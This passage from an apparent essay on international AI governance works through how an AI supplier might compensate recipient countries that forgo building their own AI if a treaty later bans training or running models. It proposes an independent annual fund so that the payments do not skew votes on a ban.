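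The Soviet approach would suit an AI rule that stopped companies from training new models but let them run existing ones. The supplier could then keep its promises on volume and price, and the recipient would not fall behind, because nobody's models would be improving. But if the existing models were already dangerous, an exception for recipients would defeat the purpose of the rule, as the Dutch feared with explosions.

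A ban on running the models would leave the recipient without a useful remedy, because release from its pledge would only allow it to build something that everyone had agreed to ban. The loss could also be much greater than under Article V, since hospitals and tax offices might depend on the service. The supplier would lose the service too, but it would keep the engineers, companies and data centres that the recipient had given up the chance to develop.

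The parties could agree on compensation in advance. For example, the recipient could get $100 million for each year it had kept its pledge, since it would have missed out on more experience each year. If the ban came after six years, it would get $600 million, more than half the budget of India's national AI programme. The supplier could pay part of this in services that the ban still allowed, such as older models or computing capacity for science.

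But if the supplier had 20 such recipients, a ban after six years would cost it $12 billion. Compensation would give the supplier a reason to oppose a ban, and recipients a reason to vote for one, whether or not safety required it. To avoid this, the supplier could pay into an independent fund every year and agree that the recipients would eventually get the money with or without a ban. The supplier would then save nothing by blocking a ban, and recipients would gain only earlier payment from one. With 20 recipients, the fund would cost the supplier $2 billion a year.
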